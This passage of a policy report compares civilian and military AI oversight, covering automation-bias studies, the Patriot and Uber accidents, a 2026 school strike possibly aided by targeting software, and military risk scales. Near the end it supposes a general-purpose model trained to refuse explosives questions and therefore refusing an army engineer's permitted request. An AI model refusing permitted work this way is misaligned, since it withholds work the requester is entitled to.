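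The other useful experiment would be to fix a fault in one field and check whether it persists in another. If retraining a model not to rely on outdated medicine lists also made it less likely to rely on outdated maps, regulators would have good reason to make its developer responsible for testing and fixing such faults. If it still relied on outdated maps, the headquarters using it would need its own tests and fix, even if the two failures looked alike.

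## Whether human oversight works the same way in offices and in war

Most of the rules described so far rely on a person to catch what testing misses. A nurse can move a patient up the queue, a caseworker can correct a claim, and an officer can take a building off the target list. One oversight rule could cover all three cases if people catch a machine's mistakes about as well in a headquarters as in an office, or at least if the same conditions help them in both places.

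### What the rules ask of the person in charge

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the EU AI Act's human oversight duty, which will apply to the hospital's ranking tool from December 2027. Directive 3000.09 sets the equivalent duty for US weapons.

| | Article 14 | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and ignore or reverse it | Can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
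| Interface | Lets people monitor the system and bring it to a halt in a safe state | Is easy for trained operators to understand, shows the system's status, and has clear procedures for switching functions on and off |
| Organisation | The provider builds in oversight measures or specifies them for the deployer, in proportion to the risk | The armed services certify that operators are trained, and regularly review the training, including for what an enemy might do |
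| Automation bias | The person can "remain aware" of it | Not mentioned |

Article 14 covers human oversight of a system while it runs, whereas the directive covers human judgment over the use of force, which a commander can exercise before releasing the weapon. So a drone could meet the directive's standard with nobody watching it, but a hospital would breach the Act if it left its ranking tool unwatched.

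Each standard depends on a vague word. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and the directive calls for "appropriate" judgment, a term its glossary doesn't define. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping that ambiguity when it reissued the directive. US officials have defended the word as deliberately flexible, because no single level of human judgment suits every weapon. Article 14 is also flexible, since its oversight measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

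Article 14 does name automation bias, but people can be aware of a bias and still not resist it, and the article doesn't set a share of errors that the overseer must catch. Its strictest provision covers remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, and requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border agencies are exempt if EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate.

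Neither text covers the headquarters' target-ranking tool. The officer who approves the list must still follow the law of armed conflict, but that law doesn't specify how many targets one person may review in an hour.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, bills and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, others require that officials keep their discretion, and others demand "meaningful" oversight. Green found that few of them cite evidence that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that most research suggests they can't. London police officers, for example, judged about three times as many face-recognition matches correct as actually were. American judges often override risk scores, but mostly to detain people whom the score would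 have released. Explanations of an algorithm's answer can increase people's trust in it when it is wrong.

In one of Green's exceptions, staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. They knew what the caller had reported, so they could check the algorithm's score against it.

Most of that research concerns offices and courts. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a military task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Ten times, each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

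Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of switching to follow the AI was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Few people were near the top of the scale, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Switching wasn't always a mistake, because the advice was often right. When the adviser was supposedly well tested, people switched most often for the human analyst, so people defer to apparent human experts as well as to machines.

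Soldiers may be better than the public at rejecting wrong AI advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds where the AI was right. For rounds where it was wrong, the researchers' statistical model estimates rates of 8.3% and 18.2%.

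The cadets still followed about one wrong recommendation in twelve, on a task with a guide in front of them. The comparison with the public also has weaknesses. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had spread. In practice rounds with no time limit, the public got 52% right, about the same as guessing, and the cadets got 77%. Kahn and colleagues still found the gap after adjusting for practice scores, but the cadets' AI classes may not have caused it. The cadets were also students, and they were not tested in combat.

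Both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of the rounds. Some people may have distrusted the AI, while others may have been confident in their first answer. Psychologists call unjustified distrust algorithm aversion, and it can be as deadly as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew dismissed correct information from their combat system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

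Experiments with doctors give less reassuring results. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of AI training, six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for those who saw unaltered advice. In a 2023 German study, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, with advice presented as coming from AI. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% correctly when the advice was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

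Results from public administration are more mixed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found that people didn't follow an algorithm any more readily than a human expert. The civil servants may have been more careful because they took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud.

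These studies show that automation bias occurs both in offices and in simulated military tasks. They don't show whether it is worse in one than the other, because the tasks, people and advice all differed. Experience helped the radiologists, and training may have helped the cadets, but neither removed the bias.

Real tools may be harder to supervise than experimental ones. In the aircraft experiments the AI was wrong about half the time, which should keep people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a tool was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A ranking tool that is right 98% of the time would be much more useful than the AI in those experiments, but its mistakes would probably be harder to notice.

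### Two accidents with a person in charge

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on March 23 and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, killing three airmen.

In the Tornado case, the operators saw the aircraft marked on their screen as a possible anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. They sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. Their communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so they had limited information about friendly aircraft. The British inquiry found that they had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

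Ten days later a Patriot unit saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. As Paul Scharre recounts in his 2018 book *Army of None*, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare them, but the system was set to fire automatically, so it launched. A person was in charge but didn't know what the order would do. The directive addresses this kind of mistake by requiring an interface to show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs.

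The British inquiry attributed the loss of the Tornado to the software's classification rules, the firing doctrine, the crew's training, missing equipment and the aircraft's identification system, which was not transmitting. Horowitz and Kahn likewise describe a chain of human and machine failures, made worse by an organisation that favoured the automatic settings. No operator seems to have faced criminal charges over either shooting.

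The second case is a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona. On March 18, 2018, it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software reclassified her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, because its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians outside a crossing. It identified a collision as imminent with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had disabled the car's original emergency braking while its own software was driving. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, got an audible warning 0.2 seconds before the impact.

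Vasquez could also have looked through the windscreen, but the NTSB found that Vasquez had been watching a television show on a phone and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. It named the distraction as the immediate cause, but also criticised Uber for weak supervision and for doing too little about the inattention that comes with watching a machine drive. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one a few months earlier. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company, but in 2020 they charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

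The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued in a 2019 paper that the human operator absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Vasquez fits the description only in part, because the job was to watch the road, and doing so would probably have saved Herzberg. But only Vasquez went to court, although Uber had chosen the software, the pause, the disabled brakes and the single operator.

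The Patriot cases come closer to what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which a system causes serious harm and nobody meets the usual conditions for blame. The crew followed their training, and each of the other failures was too small or too remote to make one person guilty. A rule that only requires a responsible person doesn't prevent either result, because a named operator may be blamed for other people's decisions, or may have such a good excuse that nobody is blamed.

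The rule would also have had different effects in the two cases. Better monitoring of Uber's operators might well have saved Herzberg, because the danger was visible from the driver's seat. In the Tornado case, the screen showed wrong information and the crew had little else to look at, so closer attention to it would probably not have saved the aircraft.

### What is known about the strike in Minab

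The strike on the girls' school in Minab is the most serious recent test of human oversight in war, and some facts about it are fairly well established. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) described in March the US military's preliminary finding that the United States fired the missile. President Trump had blamed Iran a few days earlier without offering evidence, according to ProPublica. Just Security explains that buildings on the same block belonged to the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and were lawful targets. The Washington Post (2026) reported that officials had the wrong intelligence and thought the school was an arms depot. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 182, the figure given by Iranian state media.

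AI's part in the strike on a school in Iran is disputed. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and others who blame the people gathering intelligence and building target lists. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data programs were at fault.

In September Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review, citing officials involved in it. According to the summary in Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the review found that old intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI all contributed to the strike. The headline overstates AI's role, since over-reliance on AI was one of four causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to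 EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. The Pentagon hasn't taken a public position on what AI contributed. Investigators gave their findings to the military command in April, but an official quoted by Egypt Independent said the failures went back years and needed further study. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Common Dreams reported in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. They were still unpublished in late November.

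David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but a person can approve a target that software recommended on the basis of a bad record that other people failed to update. The accounts of Albergotti's sources, Bloomberg and Petraeus could therefore all be correct. The available evidence doesn't show whether Maven's recommendation led anyone to check the site less carefully.

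Two reports suggest that the information needed to stop the strike was available. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a CNN report that, for "expediency", staff ignored repeated warnings in the Pentagon's targeting platform to re-verify old intelligence. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. If these reports are right, oversight failed because people lacked the time, or the obligation, to act on a warning they already had.

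They also bear on whether anyone is legally to blame. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the US military clearly didn't take all feasible precautions and that the strike "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

The pace of the war probably made checking harder. O'Connor reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Planners had prepared many of those targets long before and worked on them in parallel, so they had more than 86 seconds for each. But AI also cuts the number of people who look at a target and might notice, for example, a playground. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using Maven matched the targeting performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

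### What a common oversight rule could require

The evidence suggests that four conditions help a person catch a machine's mistakes: enough time, some information that doesn't come from the machine, the power to refuse its advice, and a record that lets others check the decision later. A common rule could require all four and leave the details to each field.

| | Hospital ranking patients | Planned strike on a building | Defence against an incoming missile |
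|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough minutes per patient, based on trials | Enough to check each target, with a limit on how many one person reviews | Seconds, so commanders decide beforehand when automatic fire is allowed |
| Information | The patient's condition, besides the model's ranking | A recent image and a separate source on who uses the building | Mostly the system's own display |
| Power to refuse | The nurse can reorder the queue | Anyone in the approval chain can hold the strike for a check | The operator can stop the system, but stopping may be fatal |
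| Records | Kept for the hospital and its regulator | Kept in full, though classified | Automatic logs that investigators review afterwards |

The first two columns are surprisingly similar. A building doesn't move, and the school in Minab had been separate from the base for about ten years. Officers can check such a target at roughly the pace of office work, and may have more time than a nurse has for a patient with chest pain. Military planners could object that an opening attack depends on surprise, and that extra checks would mean fewer strikes while the enemy fires back. That is a reason to shorten the checks for a mobile missile launcher, but a weak reason to skip them for a building that has been on a list for years.

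The rule becomes unworkable where a person can't safely wait. The Patriot crew had a minute, and a ship's crew facing several missiles at once may have less. Article 14's requirement that a system can halt in a safe state makes little sense for a defensive gun, which is least safe when it stops during an attack. An enemy can also jam a drone's radio link, so that no operator can approve its actions. In these cases oversight has to happen earlier, when commanders decide where to use the weapon, what it may fire at and how long it may stay switched on. The directive's limits on time and area already work this way. Medicine has similar devices, such as implanted defibrillators, which shock a failing heart without a doctor's approval. The rule should probably depend on whether a decision can wait, not on whether it is civilian or military.

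A rule about refusal also has to guard against algorithm aversion, because staff who reject good advice can kill people too, as the Vincennes crew did. If records included what the person thought before seeing the machine's advice, reviewers could see whether the advice improved decisions.

These duties should fall mainly on the organisation, which controls what the operator can't, such as workload, staffing and the age of the data. Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should show evidence that its form of oversight works and then win public approval. A defence ministry could review the evidence internally, but public approval would be difficult for secret software. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after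 grave civilian harm. A hospital would expect at least an investigation after much less serious harm.

### A test of whether oversight works

Regulators could check for oversight by having organizations confirm on a form that a trained person is in charge. The Minab strike suggests that a headquarters could fill in such a form truthfully and still bomb a school. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether overseers improve decisions. Of these, only the experiments would settle whether oversight works the same way in offices and in war.

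Researchers haven't yet directly compared human oversight in civilian and military work. Horowitz and Kahn list the lack of a non-military scenario as a limitation of their study. A better experiment would give nurses, caseworkers and targeting officers lists from the same model, with the same kind of planted error, such as an out-of-date record. The errors should be rare, perhaps one in 50, because rare errors are the ones people miss. Researchers would vary the time per item, the number of items, and whether people could consult a second source. Each group would also work without AI, since oversight is only useful if people and AI together do better than either alone.

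If extra time and a second source helped all three groups by similar amounts, regulators could write one oversight rule and let each field set its own error limit. If they helped nurses but not officers under the stress of a realistic exercise, war would need a different safeguard, such as fewer targets per day or a separate team that looks only for protected sites.

Organisations could then keep testing in daily work. Airport security already does this with software that inserts fake weapons into the X-ray scans of real bags, then notifies the screener that it was a test. A hospital could add an invented patient to the queue and remove the entry once the nurse had ranked it. A headquarters could put known schools and clinics on the target lists it uses in exercises, and count how many the staff approve. It shouldn't put them on a live list, because the test could kill people if the software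 failed to remove one.

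## Whether one risk scale can compare ordinary harm with killing

Tests like these would show how often nurses and officers miss a planted error, but not how much each error matters. A regulator responsible for both uses would need a way to compare a misranked patient with a school on a target list, if only to decide where to send inspectors first.

Engineers usually define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

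risk = probability of harm × severity of harm

The EU AI Act defines risk in nearly the same words. But Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the Act leaves "combination" open to interpretation and that the European Commission has given no specific method for calculating risk. They warn that companies could use this gap to get their products into a lower risk tier, which they call "risk hacking".

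### A chatbot and a targeting aid

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a chatbot holds 100 million conversations in a year, and one in 10,000 leads to a minor injury, such as a mild allergic reaction. In the same year, a headquarters uses a targeting aid 100 times. Each use has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a strike on the wrong building, and each wrong strike kills ten people.

- Chatbot: 100,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 10,000 minor injuries
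- Targeting aid: 100 × 1/100 × 10 = 10 deaths

To compare the two, someone has to decide how many minor injuries count as much as one death.

| Minor injuries that equal one death | Chatbot's total | Targeting aid's total | Riskier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Chatbot, by 10 times |
| 333 | 10,000 | 3,330 | Chatbot, by 3 times |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | Targeting aid, by 10 times |

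The weight of 333 comes from US Department of Transportation (2011) guidance for judging safety measures, which valued preventing a minor injury at 0.003 of preventing a death. With that weight, the chatbot is three times as risky as a tool that kills ten people a year by mistake. Many people would reject that result, but nothing in the formula shows that the weight is wrong.

The ranking also depends on whether the regulator counts total harm or risk per use. Per use, the targeting aid is over 300,000 times riskier than the chatbot, even at the weight of 333. Total harm matters most to a regulator with few inspectors, but the people inside the building have more reason to care about risk per use. Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), which sets safety rules for a US Air Force test centre, states that a hazard's probability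 is "without meaning unless it is attached to a specific exposure period".

The error rate is also hard to estimate. At the weight of 333, the targeting aid becomes the riskier system once its error rate passes 3%. Even if the headquarters used the aid 100 times in a year without a wrong strike, it could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 3%, which is barely enough to settle which system is riskier.

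### The Pentagon's scale

The US military's main safety scale sorts risks into boxes, so its users don't have to choose an exact weight. The standard, Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), is better known as MIL-STD-882E. A 2023 amendment, Change 1, is the current version according to a catalogue entry, GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). The standard has four categories of severity:

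- Catastrophic: a death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million
- Critical: permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, significant but reversible environmental damage, or a loss of at least $1 million
- Marginal: an injury that costs someone at least one working day, moderate and reversible environmental damage, or a loss of at least $100,000
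- Negligible: anything less.

Probability runs from "frequent", meaning likely to happen often in the life of one item, to "improbable", which generally means less than one chance in a million. A sixth level, "eliminated", covers hazards that engineers have removed. The cut-offs are partly convention. According to 2005 slides published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, a committee chose the numbers in the previous edition. The one-in-a-million figure came from munitions work, where it had seemed out of reach.

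Each pair of ratings gives a risk level:

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

On this matrix, the targeting aid is the riskier system. A wrong strike is catastrophic, so the risk is High even if such strikes are occasional. The chatbot causes frequent injuries, but if nobody misses a day's work because of them, they are negligible and the risk is Medium. No number of negligible injuries could raise it to High. Gasiola and colleagues find that the AI Act implies a similar "severity-first" approach.

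The matrix still contains a weight, which its designers built into the layout of the boxes. The Air Force test centre scales its own version unevenly and explains in its rules that the unevenness "articulates hazard aversion". The severity categories also contain a weight, since they put one death in the same category as a loss of $10 million.

A High risk needs a senior official's approval, whereas the AI Act bans the uses in its top tier. Under the Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), the top acquisition official of the service, or of the whole department, accepts High risks. A programme executive officer, who runs a group of programmes, accepts Serious ones, and the programme manager accepts the rest. A user representative must agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that officials might accept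 a risk they have done nothing to reduce if the military urgently needs the equipment.

### More rigour as software gains control

Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers assess software by how severe a mishap could be and how much control the software has. Like the functional safety standard IEC 61508, it doesn't rely on failure rates for software. The table shows the work MIL-STD-882E requires when a mishap could kill someone.

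| Category | What the software does | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no opportunity for a safe intervention | Analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test safety in depth |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | The same |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Gives commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | The same, except for the code |
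| Influential | Supplies safety information, but the operator doesn't have to act on it to avoid a mishap | Analyse the requirements and architecture, and test safety in depth |
| No safety impact | Neither controls hardware nor supplies safety information | None |

If developers skip the work for either of the top two categories, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as High. Someone then has to pay for the work or ask a senior official to accept the risk.

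These rules cover some software that Directive 3000.09 probably leaves out. A program that ranks targets for an officer supplies information for a critical decision, so it would probably belong in the third category, but only if independent safeguards check its output. A list of protected sites drawn from the same outdated map wouldn't be an independent safeguard.

The standard fits AI less well than ordinary software. Reading a neural network's code reveals little about what it will do, because its behaviour comes from numbers set during training. According to October 2023 slides published by NDIA, the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps of all kinds in the standard and might recommend a new edition. The Air Force test centre was still using the 2023 version in May 2026.

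The test centre's rules put the chance of human error in safety-critical work at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Engineers therefore may not rate a hazard's probability below "occasional" if a person is one of the main safeguards against it. The rule applies only to the centre's own work. If a headquarters adopted it for targeting software, any target list that relied on an officer to catch mistakes would be a High risk on the Pentagon's matrix.

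### Two tests for one weapon

The standard covers only mishaps, which it defines as events that result in "unintentional death", injury or damage, so its scale excludes the deaths a weapon is meant to cause.

In *Managing Inherent Risk*, Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026) explain why one risk scale can't compare ordinary harm with killing. They are German engineers who approach weapons from the field of self-driving cars, where developers assume that less risk is always better. Applying that assumption to the harm a weapon is supposed to do would "deprive the entire defense system of its purpose". The engineers divide the risks around a defence system into three kinds: unintended harm from the system, intended harm from the system, and harm from the threat it defends against. Engineers can manage the first much as they would in a car, but military decisions made under the law of armed conflict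 should govern the second.

That law asks different questions. Military necessity allows only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires, and proportionality rules out excessive harm to civilians. Here is how the two tests apply to one missile:

| What happens | Safety test | Legal test |
|---|---|---|
| It explodes in storage and kills its crew | A mishap | Doesn't apply, because there was no attack |
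| It hits an enemy barracks and kills soldiers | Doesn't apply, because the deaths were intended | Was the barracks a lawful target? |
| It hits a school that software had listed as a barracks | A mishap, since nobody meant to kill children | Did the attackers take feasible precautions? |
| It hits the barracks, and debris kills a neighbour, as planners had thought possible | Unclear | Was the expected harm excessive? |

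The last row is the hard case because the planners foresaw the death but did not want it. Braun and colleagues count such collateral damage as unintended harm, which engineers should reduce. The Pentagon moved in that direction with Change 1. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, the change added a definition of civilian harm and listed measures to reduce it among the requirements that engineers may have to build in. The plan behind the change mentions weapons that operators can abort after launch and warheads with adjustable explosive power. Engineers now have a reason to reduce even deaths that the law would permit.

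The two tests also differ in who applies them and when. Officials accept a mishap risk for a type of weapon before troops use it, while commanders judge proportionality for each attack. The law sets no figure for how many civilian deaths are too many. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tested how language models choose targets, had to draw on military practice for thresholds of acceptable civilian harm.

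Military proportionality can be seen as a kind of risk calculation, since it weighs expected harm against expected benefit. Civilian law does this too. The AI Act bans emotion recognition at work but permits it for medical or safety reasons, which Gasiola and colleagues read as a balance between harm and purpose. The comparison is fair only up to a point, because an employer's purpose is never to hurt the worker, and there is no common unit for weighing a civilian's death against a destroyed barracks.

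A single risk score would mislead whether or not it counted intended deaths. If it counted them, the most effective weapon would look like the most dangerous one. If it excluded them, a missile that always hit its target would look safe even if a commander aimed it at a hospital.

### Who bears the risk, and who agreed to it

Even unintended harms can be hard to compare, because the people at risk may not be the people who decide or benefit. A shopper can stop using a chatbot. A patient in a queue didn't choose the ranking tool but could benefit if the hospital runs faster. A family living next to a barracks in an enemy country neither chose the targeting aid nor benefits from it. Soldiers have more say, because MIL-STD-882E requires a representative of the forces that will use the equipment to agree to High risks. It doesn't require anyone to represent civilians who live near the target.

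Air defence is an easier case. If a battery protects a city, its debris falls on the people it defends, so they can weigh the risk from debris against the risk of attack. People who object to the battery in peacetime may demand it in a war. But Braun and colleagues concede that the risk of attack is extremely hard to calculate, because it depends on what an enemy will do.

Adding up risks can also hide that some people face more risk so that others face less. Braun and colleagues take the term "risk subsidy" from Koopman and Widen, who warn that a system can reduce harm overall and still behave unacceptably in particular conditions. A targeting aid that halved total civilian deaths but doubled them in one district would score well on total risk, yet the people in that district would have good reason to complain.

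Reversibility is easier to handle because a scale can rate permanent harm, such as a death, as more severe than harm that can be undone, such as a loss that a shop can refund. MIL-STD-882E already does this for disability and environmental damage.

### Outcomes too large for the scale

The top severity category in MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, starts at one death and has no upper limit, so a mishap that killed one mechanic would get the same severity rating as one that started a war. The standard classes a hazard as "improbable" if it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in a weapon's lifetime. Even if that hazard could start a war, its risk would be rated Medium, and the programme manager could accept it.

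AI may make this a practical problem. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* warns of unplanned escalation, and also that leaders who overestimate AI weapons may look for a conflict in which to test them.

Multiplying probability by harm doesn't help much either. Suppose each use of the targeting aid also had a one-in-a-million chance of starting a war that killed ten million people. Over 100 uses, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths, 100 times the toll from wrong strikes. But no test could confirm or rule out a chance that small, so the result would rest almost entirely on a guess. The AI Act deals with its largest risks outside the tiers, through separate duties for makers of the most capable general-purpose models. Separate treatment seems sensible for war as well, where a ban or a rule about who may launch would do more than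 a risk score.

### Prices that governments already use

Supporters of a shared scale can reply that governments routinely compare very different harms. The US Department of Transportation currently values preventing one death at $14.2 million. Economists infer this figure from the extra pay that workers get for slightly riskier jobs, so it reflects the value people place on small reductions in risk, not the price of a particular person. If 142,000 workers would each give up $100 of pay to remove a 1 in 142,000 chance of dying, together they would give up $14.2 million to prevent one death on average.

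Officials value injuries at fractions of the value they assign to a death. FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from the US regulator of lorries and buses, values a moderate injury at 0.047 of a death and a critical one at 0.593. A monetary scale can also include losses other than injuries. If the chatbot's 10,000 errors each cost a customer $50 and hurt nobody, the total would be $500,000, compared with $142 million for the targeting aid's ten deaths.

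The case for a single risk scale is strong for accidents but much weaker for deliberate killing. A government that funds safer junctions instead of better ambulances has compared the two, even if it never wrote down a weight, and publishing the weight lets people challenge it. But the $14.2 million value of a statistical life comes from the extra pay workers accept for taking small risks. It does not justify killing a person for that amount, and it has no bearing on whether an enemy soldier is a lawful target.

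Laws also limit some harms without putting them on a common scale. Aviation regulators require catastrophic failures to be extremely rare without first working out how many delayed flights equal a crash. A shared framework could set limits of this kind for deaths and use a common scale for smaller losses.

### What a shared scale can compare

A shared scale works best for unintended harms of the same kind. A regulator could use one to compare wrongful deaths from a hospital's ranking tool with those from a targeting aid, as long as it reported both the total and the number per use. It could also use the scale to decide how much testing a system needs. MIL-STD-882E bases that decision on how bad a mishap could be and how much control the software has, both of which also matter in a hospital. This would fit with *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which describes a defence organisation as carrying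 all the risks of an ordinary government department and also having to obey the law of armed conflict.

Some of the disagreement about weights would matter less if regulators published their rankings under several weights. In the worked example, anyone who thinks a death is worse than 1,000 minor injuries would rank the targeting aid as riskier, so someone who puts the figure at 5,000 and someone who puts it at 50,000 can agree on what to inspect first.

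The public doesn't know how often armed forces use targeting software or how often it leads to a wrong strike. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, by the law firm Wiley, describes a proposed Pentagon programme that would collect cases in which AI caused or could foreseeably cause "unintended harm". If the programme also recorded how many times staff had used each system, it could supply both numbers. Determining whether the intended deaths were lawful would still take an investigation of each strike.

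Data cannot determine how much weight a risk scale should give to each harm. Drivers and patients can influence the weights applied to them through elections, public consultations and the courts, but people who live near a barracks have no say in how an attacking country values their lives. A defence ministry that had to publish its weights would at least have to state whether a foreign civilian's death counts as much as a citizen's.

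## Whether civilian and military AI can be kept apart

A government could avoid comparing lost refunds with deaths by giving war its own risk scale and rules. Regulators would then need a boundary between civilian and military AI that is reliable enough for both sets of rules to work. But AI constantly moves between civilian and military use, and in 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether a company could impose the same limits on both.

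### How AI crosses the boundary

The simplest way for civilian AI to enter military use is for the military to buy it. In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War told officials to put the latest commercial models into service within 30 days of their public release, and to treat this as a main criterion when choosing suppliers. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes a plan to run xAI's Grok, which the public can also use, on classified military networks. A soldier and a shop assistant may therefore start using the same model within weeks of each other, and any fault in it could affect both. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accepted that danger in the strategy, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

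Armies also share computing and data with civilians. The Pentagon rents cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which also serve shops and hospitals. The American company Clearview AI built a face-recognition database from billions of photographs on websites and social media, many of which people had posted for their friends, and sold access to US police. In 2022 it gave access to Ukraine's defence ministry, which used it to identify dead soldiers, among other things. The EU AI Act now bans building such a database by indiscriminate scraping, but the ban does not cover an army doing so purely for military purposes.

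Open-weight models are the hardest to keep out of military use. Their developers publish the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download a model, retrain it and run it on their own computers. In 2024 researchers linked to China's army described ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool they had built on Meta's Llama. Meta's terms banned military use, but the company had no way to recall a model that had already been downloaded.

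### Civilian rules that change what armies can buy

Civilian law can affect military AI even when it exempts the armed forces. In *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Cheverton (2025) warns defence officials not to rely on such exemptions.

One way civilian rules can affect military AI is through general-purpose models. Suppose a regulator required companies to train their models to refuse questions about explosives. A company would rather train one model than two, so an army engineer who asked how to demolish a bridge might get a refusal too, even though the rule didn't apply to the army.

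The other works through the size of the market. Police forces and intelligence agencies buy similar surveillance tools. If a tool costs $60 million to develop, and 29 police forces and one defence ministry split the cost equally, each pays $2 million. If a new law stops the police from using it, the ministry must pay the whole $60 million or go without. Cheverton considers this a particular concern in counterterrorism and covert surveillance, where the tools are technically complex.

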